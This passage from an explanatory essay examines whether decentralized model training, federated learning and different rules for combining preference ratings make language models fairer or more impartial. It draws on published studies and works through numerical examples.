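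Small machines could help because Pluralis split up the model as well as the data. It divided the model's 32 layers into seven stages, and each machine held only one stage. Coordinating programs sent text to a machine holding the first stage, then passed the resulting numbers to a machine holding the second, and so on through the last. They then sent corrections back along the same route. Machines holding the same stage averaged 5% of their weights every 20 steps to keep their copies similar.

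Outside contributors could join only the five middle stages. Their machines received numbers that the first stage had computed from the text, not the text itself, so they had even less say over the data than Covenant-72B's contributors. Pluralis chose the data, 500 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages filtered for educational content. An admission server checked that each newcomer was running unmodified software and let in up to 60 machines at a time. Of the 612 internet addresses that asked to join, 208 got in. The rest were kept out mostly because the run was full.

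Avraham and colleagues also write that no single party possesses the full weights. This appears to hold for the outside contributors, but Pluralis ran machines in all seven stages and regularly saved their weights, so it could have assembled the whole model. Pluralis also trained the first 5,000 of 60,000 steps alone, and only its own machines calculated the averages. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that "this run was not decentralized" and say their goal is a protocol without central coordination.

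The main result is that the model learned almost as well as one trained in a single cluster. In a 27,000-step comparison using the same data and compression methods, the single-cluster model's prediction error was only slightly lower. This is encouraging for training on scattered hardware, but it weakens the case that such training makes models more impartial. If distributed training closely reproduces what a central run would have learned from the same text, there is little reason to expect a different slant.

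Two older projects accepted only approved participants. According to Lidin and colleagues, INTELLECT-1 trained a model with 10 billion weights on a trillion tokens, using up to 14 groups of machines. Psyche Consilience trained one with 40 billion weights on 1.2 trillion tokens from FineWeb, its companion FineWeb-2 and a collection of computer code. Pluralis's educational pages also come from FineWeb, so projects with separate contributors drew on some of the same text.

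A newer project, Marin, shows that training can be open without recruiting strangers' computers. It began training a model in September 2026 on computing power donated by the foundation of Jen-Hsun and Lori Huang, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). The model uses 23 billion of its 535 billion weights for any one token, and the plan was to train it on 18 trillion tokens by December 1. That takes about five times as much arithmetic as training Covenant-72B, by the usual rough estimate of multiplying weights in use by tokens. Marin publishes its code, experiments and training logs, so outsiders can follow many of its choices, though this doesn't by itself give them a say in those choices.

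### No published test of slant

There appears to be no published test of Covenant-72B or Pluralis-8B for political slant or group bias. Lidin and colleagues tested Covenant-72B on science questions, common sense, mathematics and following instructions. Avraham and colleagues judged Pluralis-8B mainly by its prediction error. Lidin and colleagues also compared Covenant-72B with INTELLECT-1 and Psyche Consilience, but only on ability, so the comparison doesn't show whether those projects' developers tested for bias.

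This is a notable gap in projects that describe themselves as democratizing AI, and it would be easy to fill for Covenant-72B. The team has published the weights, including a chat version and copies saved during training. Anyone with suitable hardware could give the chat model paired political requests like the ones Anthropic uses, and run the same test on a centrally trained model. For a fair comparison, both models would need to be trained on the same text. Otherwise, any difference could come from the data rather than from decentralized training.

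### How far the choice of text moves bias scores

Contributors don't choose the training text, so it matters how much that choice affects a model. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 models on two tests of stereotypes, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. The models had about a billion weights each and differed only in their training data. A typical test item pairs a sentence that calls people in Italy lazy with an otherwise identical one that calls them diligent. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns the stereotyped sentence a higher probability, so 50% means no overall preference.

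The table gives the lowest and highest scores on each test, along with the scores for FineWeb-Edu and for DCLM-Baseline, the DCLM project's main dataset. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Training text | CrowS-Pairs, % | StereoSet, % |
|---|---|---|
| DCLM-Baseline, top 3% by an educational filter | 52.0 (49.6–54.4) | 60.0 (57.9–62.1) |
| FineWeb-Pro | 57.8 (55.4–60.1) | 59.4 (57.3–61.4) |
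| FineWeb-Edu | 57.2 (54.8–59.5) | 61.4 (59.3–63.5) |
| DCLM-Baseline | 59.2 (56.8–61.5) | 61.9 (59.9–64.0) |
| Falcon+CC, top 10% by a quality filter | 59.8 (57.4–62.1) | 63.7 (61.6–65.7) |

The data can clearly make a difference. On CrowS-Pairs, the lowest and highest scores are almost eight points apart and their intervals don't overlap, though picking the two extremes out of 25 models exaggerates the gap somewhat. FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline differ much less, by about 2 points on CrowS-Pairs and half a point on StereoSet, with overlapping intervals. On this evidence, it's hard to say whether Pluralis's choice of text was better or worse than Covenant AI's.

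Some of the variation is also due to chance. Yahia and colleagues tested ten smaller models trained on the same text, but with different random starting weights and with the text in a different order. Their scores still differed by up to 3.9 points on CrowS-Pairs and 2.9 on StereoSet. If the 25 larger models vary by chance as much as these ten do, chance would account for about half of the variance in their scores. This is only a rough estimate, because larger models may vary less by chance.

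All 25 models scored above 50% on both tests, and only one had an interval that included 50%. The coordinator can change the score by a few points by choosing a different web collection, but the model will still prefer stereotypes with nearly every choice. This preference seems to be the shared part of a bias, which averaging can't remove. Yahia and colleagues found that models prefer a stereotyped wording more strongly when its words appear together more often in the training text. This is a likely reason for the shared bias, since most large web collections probably have many of these combinations in common.

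Blending datasets didn't reliably average their biases either. A model trained on 75% DCLM-Baseline and 25% Dolma, another public collection, scored 63.5% on StereoSet, while models trained on only one of the two scored 61.9% and 61.0%. The gaps are within the margin of error, so the blend may not be worse than either dataset alone, but there is no sign that it's better. The effects of filtering were just as hard to predict. Keeping only the top 10% of documents by one quality measure raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points for Falcon+CC and lowered it by 1.9 for DCLM-Baseline.

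A model that scores exactly 50% is not necessarily free of stereotypes. A model from the Pythia family scored 43.6% on CrowS-Pairs before any training, when its weights were random and it couldn't have learned any stereotypes, so something else about the sentences must affect the score. The tests also concern social groups, so the choice of text might change political slant more or less than it changed these scores.

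In a model called OLMo 2 1B, bias scores rose fastest during the first 7% of pretraining and changed little afterwards, even through fine-tuning. If large models behave the same way, the stereotypes in a distributed project's model depend in large part on the text the coordinator picks before the first contributor connects, and later corrections may reduce them less than developers would like.

### The case for many separate models

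Advocates can reasonably reply that contributors don't need to influence one shared model if cheaper training lets them build their own. Toth and Oprisa (2026), in *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, argue that at present "whoever controls the largest clusters controls the frontier." They work at Spheroid Labs, which is developing a way to train on small machines. If many more organizations could train models, a university, a language community and a political foundation could each choose their own training text and fine-tuning. Users could then pick from models with different leanings, which is one way Fisher and colleagues propose to approximate neutrality.

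This would decentralize the decisions that matter, so the argument is sound in principle, but the hardware is an obstacle. Training Covenant-72B with 20 peers took at least 160 B200 processors. The resulting model was about as capable as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, compared with 65.6% for Llama, and 80.6% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, compared with 84.3%. Covenant-72B was trained on about half as much text, but a group that needs users to choose its model over the best ones of late 2026 would need a much more capable model.

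Pluralis-8B is more encouraging because a contributor could take part with a single graphics card. Pluralis, the organizer, still supplied 44 machines (8 for the first stage, 16 for the last and 4 for each of the five in between), alongside about 60 from outsiders. The system also processed only 63% as much text per unit of computing power as a standard cluster. Any cost saving from distributed training therefore has to come from using hardware that would otherwise be idle or that costs less to rent.

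BlockTrain would require the least from contributors. Each worker trains one block of the model towards that block's own objective and needs only a few gigabytes of graphics memory. Toth and Oprisa nearly matched the results of ordinary training, but with a small model trained on WikiText, a modest collection of Wikipedia articles. When they simulated slow connections, quality dropped sharply once fewer than about 60% of updates arrived in time. It is not yet known whether the method works for a model that people would want to use.

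A group's money may also matter more than whether contributors agree with its outlook. Bittensor pays contributors in tokens, so a group with an unpopular outlook could in principle hire them to train a model that most of them would dislike. This helps variety because no group has to win a vote first, but it favours groups that can pay. Independent groups may still end up with similar models if they all start from the FineWeb or DCLM datasets, as the existing projects largely did.

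A group that mainly wants different answers can save money by fine-tuning a model that somebody else has published. Covenant AI's own fine-tuning used about 1% as much text as its pretraining. A small organization can afford far more experiments at that scale, and it decides what the examples contain.

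## Federated learning on data that stays with its owners

Contributors to Covenant-72B trained on text that the coordinator assigned to them. In federated learning, each contributor trains on records that only it holds, such as a hospital's patient files, so differences between contributors can affect the shared model. The coordinator never sees the records, but it chooses the formula that combines everyone's work.

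### Federated averaging and its weights

Training goes in rounds, as it did for Covenant-72B. The standard way to combine the contributors' parameters (the model's internal numbers) at the end of a round is federated averaging:

θ_new = (n₁/n) × θ₁ + (n₂/n) × θ₂ + … + (n_K/n) × θ_K

Here θᵢ stands for contributor *i*'s parameters after training, nᵢ for its number of records and *n* for the total number. The fractions are the contributors' weights in the average, so contributors with larger datasets count for more, as *Achieving Distributive Justice in Federated Learning via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) points out. But the method would work with any other weights that add up to one.

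Suppose three communities share a health chatbot and need a single setting, between 0 and 1, for how readily it tells people to see a doctor. The first community has 8,000 records and wants 0.8, the second has 1,500 and wants 0.2, and the third has 500 and wants 0.1. Each community's loss is the squared distance between the shared setting and the one it wants. If each trains until it reaches its own preferred value, weighting by records gives

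0.80 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.675

while equal weights give (0.8 + 0.2 + 0.1) / 3, or about 0.37. The coordinator could also look for the setting that makes the worst-served community's loss as small as possible. That setting is 0.45, halfway between the two extreme wishes.

| Rule | Setting | Distance from 1st community | From 2nd | From 3rd | Average loss per record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
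| Weight by records | 0.675 | 0.125 | 0.475 | 0.575 | 0.063 |
| Equal weights | 0.367 | 0.433 | 0.167 | 0.267 | 0.158 |
| Protect the worst-served | 0.450 | 0.350 | 0.250 | 0.350 | 0.114 |

All three rules can seem procedurally neutral. Weighting by records treats every record alike, equal weighting treats every community alike, and the third favours no community in advance. The result of equal weighting also depends on who counts as a community. If the largest community joined as eight clinics with 1,000 records each, equal weighting would give 0.67, almost the same as weighting by records.

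Giving more weight to institutions with more data has had mixed effects. In *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, Malkani (2026) trained models on heart-disease records from four hospitals. Weighting hospitals by their number of records instead of equally raised average accuracy from 70.9% to 74.3%, but lowered accuracy at the worst-served hospital from 66.6% to 63.0%. But with skin images from six medical centres, weighting by records improved both the average and the worst-served centre's result by about 5 percentage points. Malkani suggests that larger centres send less noisy updates. Giving those updates more weight can help everyone when the same diagnosis is right for every centre, but it is less likely to help communities that want different things.

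### Chang and Shokri's census experiment

Combining contributors can affect fairness even when they all have the same amount of data. Chang and Shokri (2023), in *Bias Propagation in Federated Learning*, treated the 50 US states and Puerto Rico as 51 parties and gave each 1,000 training records and 2,000 test records from census data. Weighting the parties by number of records is therefore the same as weighting them equally, so differences in size can't explain the results.

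Chang and Shokri trained small neural networks to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, had public health insurance or had a job. They trained the networks in three ways: separately for each party (standalone), by federated averaging, and centrally on all parties' combined records. They tested every model on each party's own test records and averaged the results over the parties and five runs.

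Their main measure was the equalized-odds gap, which is the largest difference between groups in how often the model makes the favourable prediction for people with the same true outcome. For example, if the model recognizes 60% of the men who earn over $50,000 but 45% of the women who do, the gap is at least 0.15. The last row of the table comes from a separate test, in which models predicted from photographs whether celebrities were young.

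| Task and groups compared | Standalone | Centralized | Federated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, by sex | 0.146 | 0.177 | 0.198 |
| Income, by race | 0.506 | 0.478 | 0.514 |
| Health insurance, by sex | 0.042 | 0.034 | 0.029 |
| Health insurance, by race | 0.226 | 0.170 | 0.161 |
| Employment, by sex | 0.092 | 0.059 | 0.059 |
| Employment, by race | 0.374 | 0.243 | 0.237 |
| Age in photographs, by sex | 0.219 | 0.222 | 0.264 |

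On the income task, federated training raised accuracy from 73.8% to 78.5% but widened the gap between men and women from 0.146 to 0.198. Centralized training also widened it to 0.177, so more than half of the increase came with pooling the states' information by either method. Chang and Shokri attribute the rest to the federated algorithm, but this is less certain because the centralized gap had a standard deviation of 0.030 across runs. Their second measure, which compares favourable predictions regardless of the true outcome, better supports their explanation. It rose from 0.167 to 0.203 with centralized training and to 0.217 with federated training, and it varied much less between runs.

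For health insurance and employment, federated training matched or slightly beat centralized training, and both narrowed the gaps. One likely reason is that the states had a similar mix of groups in these datasets but a more varied mix in the income data. Ozdayi and Kantarcioglu (2021) had already found in *The Impact of Data Distribution on Fairness and Robustness in Federated Learning* that models became more biased as the parties' data grew less alike, sometimes with little change in accuracy. But this can't be the whole explanation, because federated training still produced the widest gap on the celebrity photographs, which Chang and Shokri divided among the parties at random.

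### How one party's bias reaches the others

On the income task, most parties ended up with a more biased model than the one they had trained alone. The parties that gained were those whose own models had been the most biased. This is expected, since averaging pulls all the models towards the middle. In each round, training at the most biased party increased bias and averaging then reduced it, while the reverse happened at the least biased party.

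Some of this pattern is built into the comparison, because a party that starts with a large gap has more room to improve. Chang and Shokri therefore recalculated each round's average without one party's update and checked how the gap changed for each of the others. Leaving out a biased party generally narrowed the others' gaps, and the harm from the most biased parties accumulated throughout training.

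Chang and Shokri traced the bias to 104 of the model's 1,792 parameters, which are applied directly to the input for sex. Training by biased parties enlarged these parameters, which made sex count for more in the predictions, and averaging passed part of the increase on to all the parties. When Chang and Shokri shrank the 104 parameters to a tenth after training, the gap fell from 0.198 to 0.05, and accuracy fell by only 0.6 percentage points. Multiplying them by ten raised the gap to 0.96, close to the maximum of 1.

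This is strong evidence about how the bias spread in this model, but the repair requires a separate input for sex. Chang and Shokri acknowledge that a model without one can still be biased through related information, such as a postcode that indicates a person's likely race. A large language model has no separate input for its users' politics either, so there is no obvious small set of parameters to shrink.

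Four other federated algorithms gave a similar income result to federated averaging, with gaps of about 0.20. A fifth, Scaffold, reduced the gap to 0.099 but was less accurate than the standalone models. Chang and Shokri also trained on skin images from four medical centres. Compared with standalone training, federated averaging widened the accuracy gap between the sexes at all four, but it also lowered accuracy and gave unstable results. Malkani's newer experiments use images from the same collection but compare medical centres instead of the sexes, so they don't settle whether federated averaging widens the gap between the sexes.

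Research on this question also relies heavily on one old dataset. *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024) found that 33 of 48 studies used Adult, which comes from a 1994 US census survey. Agreement among those studies is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they didn't share a dataset.

### Fairness-aware training and its costs

One remedy is to give more weight to records from under-represented combinations of group and outcome, such as women with high incomes. Chang and Shokri tried this on the income task, with each party calculating the new weights from its own records, so no one had to share them. The gap between the sexes fell from 0.198 to 0.045, while accuracy fell only from 78.5% to 78.1%.

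However, reweighting by sex left the racial gap at about 0.52, and it improved the model's performance for women partly by reducing it for men. When the parties reweighted by race instead, the racial gap fell from 0.514 to 0.367 and the gap between the sexes hardly changed. Somebody therefore has to decide which groups to protect, and parties with different problems may disagree.

Other remedies protect badly served contributors instead of demographic groups. In agnostic federated learning, which Rance and Svoboda (2025) describe in *Can Private Machine Learning Be Fair?*, the coordinator assumes the least favourable weighting of the contributors' losses and minimizes the result. If Fᵢ is contributor *i*'s loss and pᵢ its weight, the aim is

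min over θ, max over p, of p₁F₁(θ) + p₂F₂(θ) + … + p_K F_K(θ)

If the weights can take any values that add up to one, the least favourable choice puts all the weight on whoever has the highest loss. In the chatbot example, this gives a weighted loss of 0.45.

A gentler method, q-fair federated learning (q-FFL), raises each contributor's loss to a power. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, write its objective as

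J(θ) = (1/K) × [F₁(θ)^(q+1) + … + F_K(θ)^(q+1)] / (q + 1)

During training, this method multiplies each contributor's update by its loss to the power *q*. When *q* is 0, all contributors count equally and the chatbot's setting is 0.37. The setting rises to 0.43 when *q* is 1 and approaches 0.45 as *q* grows. The largest community benefits because it had the highest loss under equal weights. These methods protect the group with the highest loss, which isn't always a small one.

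Protecting the worst-served makes results worse for everyone else. In the example, the average loss per record is 0.114 at a setting of 0.45, compared with 0.063 when the coordinator weights by records. The worst-case rule also rewards exaggeration. If the smallest community claimed to want 0 instead of 0.1, the rule would lower the setting from 0.45 to 0.40. The same claim would lower it by only 0.005 under weighting by records.

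A high loss may also mean bad data. *FedPCA* (2025) compared contributors with rare data to contributors with mislabelled data and found that both had higher losses than the rest. A fairness method that gave more influence to contributors with rare data therefore also gave more to those with mislabelled data.

Even when these methods work as intended, they only equalize the model's performance across contributors. A model could perform equally well for all three communities and still treat women worse than men in each.

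### Filters that mistake minorities for attackers

A plain average is easy to sabotage, because a single extreme update can move it as far as the sender likes. Researchers call contributors Byzantine if they send faulty or malicious updates, and have designed several robust rules to limit the damage. One takes the median of each parameter instead of the mean. Another, the trimmed mean, discards the highest and lowest values before averaging. A third, Krum, picks the update closest to its neighbours. In the chatbot example, the median is 0.2, and it stays there no matter how low a number the smallest community sends.

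These rules can limit the damage from an attack. When Malkani made one of the six skin-image centres an attacker, accuracy fell by an average of 9.4 percentage points with plain averaging but only 2.2 to 5.5 points with the robust rules. The rules can also help a model recognize rare cases. In *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026), an attack left a plainly averaged model almost unable to detect the rarer of two classes, with a score of 0.03 out of 1. Robust aggregation raised the score to 0.39, still well short of the 0.72 that plain averaging achieved without an attack. The class was not a demographic group, but the result is a good reason not to abandon filters altogether.

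An honest contributor with unusual data can look like an attacker. Rance and Svoboda show this with six contributors who train a model on a simple logical rule, "return 1 if either input is 1". One combination of inputs appears only in the sixth contributor's data. The filters Krum and the trimmed mean both reject the sixth contributor's updates, even though nobody is attacking. The resulting model is right on 100% of the other five contributors' cases but only 50% of the sixth's. Giving rare contributors more weight can't help after a filter has rejected their updates.

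A better filter would not fully solve this. Rance and Svoboda imagine a different rule under which the sixth contributor's examples are wrong. The contributor would send the same update, but now the coordinator ought to reject it. A filter that uses only the updates can't be right in both cases.

The example is deliberately extreme. When Rance and Svoboda used real census data, the accuracy gap between common and uncommon records grew by about 2 percentage points with the trimmed mean and half a point with Krum. They also tested a filter that rejects updates that make the model noticeably less fair. It stopped an attack aimed at fairness, but in another small example it rejected an honest contributor whose data would have made the model fairer later in training.

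In Malkani's experiments, the most unusual contributors lost influence, and they were not always the smallest. On the heart-disease data, every robust rule discounted Switzerland, which had only 30 training patients. On the skin images, the unweighted median cut the largest centre's influence to about half of an equal share and increased the smallest centre's. A related rule, the geometric median, raised accuracy at the smallest centre from 76.6% to 91.3%, but the overall score fell from 49.6% to 44.2%.

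Weighting a median by records can cause a more serious problem. The largest skin-image centre held 53.4% of the training data, so the record-weighted median was that centre's update in every round. Accuracy at the second-largest centre was 43.1%, compared with 74.3% under record-weighted averaging. The five smaller centres would have lost almost nothing by leaving. In the chatbot example, the same rule would choose 0.8, the value the largest community wants.

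Excluding an honest contributor by mistake can also do more harm than an attack. Malkani compared runs in which each of the two largest heart hospitals attacked with runs in which that hospital stayed out. Under three unweighted robust rules, losing the hospital's honest data lowered accuracy by 15 to 19 percentage points, and the attack itself lowered it by at most another 2.6.

Fairness-aware training makes filtering even harder, because it enlarges the updates from contributors the model serves badly, and a filter may mistake a large update for an attack. Sun and colleagues try to solve this by giving the coordinator 20 trusted, labelled examples of each category. Their method, FUSE, uses these examples to estimate what honest updates could look like and rejects updates that don't fit. Across four image and text tests, its accuracy under the worst attack was 3.9 to 30.1 percentage points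 higher than the best alternative's. It also rejected fewer than 10% of the updates from badly served honest contributors.

This is good progress for tasks such as recognizing handwritten digits, where people agree on the labels. For a contested political question, whoever picked the trusted examples would also decide which views count as honest.

### The November 2026 proposal for preference training

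Jiang and colleagues at Iowa State University propose using federated learning for preference feedback. Each contributor would train a model on its own raters' choices and send a small update to a server, which would average the updates. In a version without a server, contributors would average their models directly with their neighbours'. They give three arguments for the proposal, only one of which is directly about representation.

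The first argument for leaving ratings with their owners is privacy. A doctor's rating of a medical answer may reveal something about a patient, and a citizen's rating of a political answer may reveal the citizen's views. Jiang and colleagues argue that privacy laws make it risky to collect such ratings in one place. This is a good reason not to move them, but a rater's bias affects the model update in the same way wherever the ratings are stored. Privacy can make the raters more representative only if it leads people to take part who would otherwise have stayed out.

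Privacy protections can work against representation. Differential privacy protects individuals by adding random noise during training, which can reduce accuracy more for some groups than for others. Demelius et al. (2025) found in *Private and Fair Machine Learning* that careful tuning does not reliably remove this difference. Secure aggregation, which Jiang and colleagues also recommend, hides individual updates from the server. *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) notes that this often makes it impossible to use robust aggregation rules.

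The second argument, about representing people outside the usual pool of raters, depends on how much weight those people would get. The formula proposed for the federated version weights each contributor by its number of preference records. A rural clinic with 5% of the records would get 5% of the weight, so taking part would not by itself give it much influence.

The serverless version instead uses neighbour-to-neighbour averaging, which is designed to count every contributor equally in the long run, whatever the size of its dataset. In the chatbot example, removing the server would therefore move the target from 0.675 to about 0.37. It would also give organizations a reason to join several times under different names.

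Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that averaging conflicting preferences may produce a model that suits nobody. They suggest giving communities their own adapted versions, which might be more representative but not more even-handed.

Third, they argue that a distributed system can grow more easily and is harder to corrupt, since robust rules can limit what any attacker does. Yet they accept that no existing method can distinguish a community that genuinely distrusts medical institutions from an attacker spreading medical misinformation. They suggest comparing updates with those of a few trusted contributors, but the coordinator would still choose whom to trust.

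The experiments so far are very small. Jiang and colleagues used a language model with about 16 million parameters, 120 preference pairs from two public datasets and five simulated contributors. Training on all the data in one place reduced the loss from about 0.69 to 0.42. The best distributed method, which used no central server, reduced it to 0.55.

They were mainly testing for a problem they call reference drift. Preference training of this kind measures a model's progress against a reference copy, so contributors with different copies are in effect training towards different goals. In the federated version, regularly giving everyone the same new reference copy lowered the loss to about 0.62, and the model learned almost nothing without this step. In the serverless version, the loss fell to 0.55 without the equivalent step but stayed near its starting value with it.

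None of these experiments measured political slant, fairness gaps between demographic groups, or how well the model worked for the contributor it served worst. Jiang and colleagues propose that future benchmarks measure the last two. They do not settle who should control the server, but they consider a small group of auditing organizations more practical than a fully serverless network, which might have nobody to hold responsible for a harmful model. Those organizations would need the power to exclude contributors, and they would have the same difficulty telling a minority from an attacker.

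## How preference ratings are combined

Federated preference training leaves ratings with the people who gave them, but the developer still has to combine conflicting ratings to train one model. The usual method works like a voting rule, though developers seldom describe it that way. Even when every rater has an equal say, the rule and the answers raters compare can change which answer wins.

### From choices to scores

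A reward model gives each answer a score, *r*. To learn the scores from pairwise choices, developers usually assume that the gap between two scores determines how often people choose one answer over the other. The Bradley-Terry formula, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1952, is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that scores 1 point higher than the other wins 73% of the time, and one that scores 2 points higher wins 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible.

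The formula gives each answer a single score, regardless of who is rating it. This suits raters who agree about what makes an answer good but sometimes make mistakes. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls anything that influences a rating but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's politics, "hidden context". If 60% of raters firmly support one side and 40% the other, the reward model learns the same thing as it would from raters who all find one answer slightly better.

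Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when raters differ in such hidden ways, the learned scores rank answers by their Borda count, which is an answer's average win rate against the other answers. They assume unlimited ratings, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short version of the argument. At the best-fitting scores, each answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual one, since otherwise a small change to its score would improve the fit. A higher score also means a higher predicted win rate against every opponent. Ranking the answers by score must therefore give the same order as ranking them by actual average win rate. Ernst Zermelo published the key equation in a 1929 paper on tournament results.

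### How a third answer changes the winner

Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. The last column gives the scores that best fit these choices, with A's score set to zero.

| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average win rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 0.31 |
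| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | −1.24 |

B gets the highest score although 60% of raters prefer A to B. The fitted scores predict that 58% of people would choose B over A, but only 40% do. If the developer removes C and raters' preferences stay the same, A wins 60 to 40.

The result also depends on how often C appears. If the developer draws both answers in each pair independently from a pool, B wins when C makes up more than a fifth of the pool, and A wins when C makes up less. Whoever fills the pool can therefore affect the result without changing any ratings.

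The choice of answers in the pool can also decide whether a balanced one wins. In the earlier 60–40 vote between two one-sided essays, a two-sided summary lost to the majority's essay. Suppose every rater ranks the summary second, behind their own side's essay. The majority's essay then has an average win rate of 60% and the summary 50%, so the summary also loses under the Borda count. If the pool gains a clumsier summary that everyone ranks just below the good one, the good summary's average rises to 67%, because it always beats the clumsy one, while the majority's essay stays at 60%. A developer could include the clumsy summary to help the balanced answer win, or leave it out to favor the majority's side.

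Many developers change the rule again, perhaps unintentionally, by replacing each split vote with the majority's choice before training. Halpern and colleagues explain that this produces Copeland's rule, which ranks answers by how many other answers they beat in head-to-head majority votes. In the A, B, C example, A beats both B and C, so it ranks first.

Near-duplicates cause a similar problem. Language models often produce many paraphrases of the same answer, and a second copy of C would raise B's average win rate from 70% to 80%. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours. It works, but somebody has to define "close", for example by deciding whether a moral and an economic argument for a carbon tax count as one answer or two.

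Real reward models can also depart from the Borda count, because they apply the same learned features to every answer and can't adjust each score separately. In a simple model of this kind, one answer can score higher than another even when every rater prefers the other. Such agreement is rare, but when it occurs, all the standard voting rules rank the preferred answer higher.

### Arrow's theorem and the choice of rule

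May's theorem singles out majority rule when there are two options, but no rule has the same standing when there are three or more. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) summarizes Kenneth Arrow's 1951 result, the best known on the subject.

Arrow considered rules that combine individual rankings into one collective ranking. He required a rule to return a complete, consistent order for any combination of individual rankings. If everyone prefers A to B, the rule must rank A above B. The collective order of A and B must also depend only on how people rank those two, not on what they think of a third option, C. Arrow proved that the only rule meeting all these conditions is a dictatorship, in which one person's preferences always prevail.

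The usual way out is to give up the last condition, as the Borda count does. This leaves many rules to choose from, and they can disagree completely. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

The Borda count makes C the winner. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. A third rule, ranked pairs, compares the options two at a time. Here the majorities form a cycle, since A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Ranked pairs drops the narrowest victory, A's over B, so B wins. All three rules treat voters alike and options alike, so a developer can't choose between them on the basis of procedural neutrality.

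Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers already make such choices implicitly and should make them openly. In one proposal, a jury of several people ranks the same answers, and an explicit voting rule combines the rankings before reward-model training begins. In another, a model predicts how different kinds of people would rate each answer, and the developer simulates a vote among a representative sample of them. Conitzer and colleagues expect fairer systems, fewer oversights and wider public acceptance, which is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it. A more certain benefit is that outsiders with access to the ratings could rerun the vote under a different rule and see whether the winner changes.

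### What comparisons leave out

A comparison records which answer someone prefers but not how strongly, and a better rule for combining ratings can't recover that information. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-advice chatbot whose customers mostly come from well-off families. Most of them prefer answers that don't mention the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to leave it out. This benefits the majority slightly but greatly harms poorer students. But Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that favouring whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

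Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much average welfare this missing information can cost. They assume that each person values every answer somewhere between 0 and 1 and follows a personal Bradley-Terry formula. The number β sets how reliably people choose the answer they value more. Distortion is the best achievable average value divided by the average value that a method achieves, in the worst case. If each person gives one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

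D = (β / 2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

When β is 5, someone who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 99.3% of the time, and D is about 2.5. Suppose 20% of people value a special answer at 1 and all others at 0, while the other 80% value it at 0 and all others at 0.1. The first group nearly always chooses the special answer, and the second group chooses it 38% of the time. The special answer therefore wins almost exactly half of its comparisons, as every other answer does. The ratings don't show that the special answer has an average value of 0.20 and each of the others only 0.08.

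This limit holds however many people take part. It is much lower when people choose less consistently, because how often they choose an answer then reflects how strongly they feel. At a β of 1, D is only 1.08. Asking each person for more than one comparison can also help. Halpern and colleagues cite work showing that, under certain assumptions, two comparisons per person provide enough information about the mix of preferences to pursue other goals, such as favouring broadly acceptable answers. But the developer has to know that both comparisons came from the same person and use a method that takes advantage of this.

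Standard preference training can produce more distortion than the minimum. Gölz and colleagues show that if the model can move any distance from its starting version, the distortion is at most D squared, or 6.4 when β is 5. For large β, the distortion can be at least twice the minimum. The shorter method, which skips the reward model, has the same distortion in their analysis.

In practice, training penalizes a model for changing too much, and the loss can then grow exponentially with β. In Gölz and colleagues' example, raters mostly compare answers *a* and *b* with a third answer, *c*, which the majority loves but the starting model almost never gives. The majority mildly likes *a* and sees no value in *b*, while a tiny minority loves *b*. Both answers lose to *c* nearly every time, but *b* loses slightly less often because a few raters love it, so it scores higher than *a*. The penalty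 prevents a switch to *c*, so the model gives *b*, which almost nobody wants. If the developer also chooses the two answers in a pair together instead of independently, the loss can have no upper limit. Both results require a careful choice of pairs, and it is still unknown how large the loss can get when raters compare only answers typical of the starting model.

Nash learning from human feedback achieves the minimum distortion, D, with or without the penalty. It uses no scores and looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat on average in head-to-head comparisons. In the A, B, C example, it always gives A. For the 23 voters, whose majorities form a cycle, it gives B 64% of the time, A 27% and C 9%.

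However, a method can produce high average welfare without being impartial. In the 60–40 vote, Nash learning would always produce the majority's essay, because that essay beats every alternative, including the two-sided summary.

### What raters gain by exaggerating

All of this assumes that people rate honestly, but they may have reason not to. Under the Borda count, the 60% who rank the answers A, B, C get their second choice, B. If slightly more than a third of them mark C as better than B whenever that pair comes up, despite preferring B, then B's average win rate drops below 60% and A wins.

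Numerical ratings are just as easy to manipulate. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, three people would honestly rate an answer 3, 6 and 6, for an average of 5. The first person can lower the average to 4 by reporting 0. The median is 6 either way, so that person gains nothing by exaggerating, but their honest low rating has no effect either.

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove that a single dishonest rater can make the results of one existing method almost arbitrarily bad. In their example, one rater disagrees strongly with the others and overstates a preference about a feature that none of them cares about.

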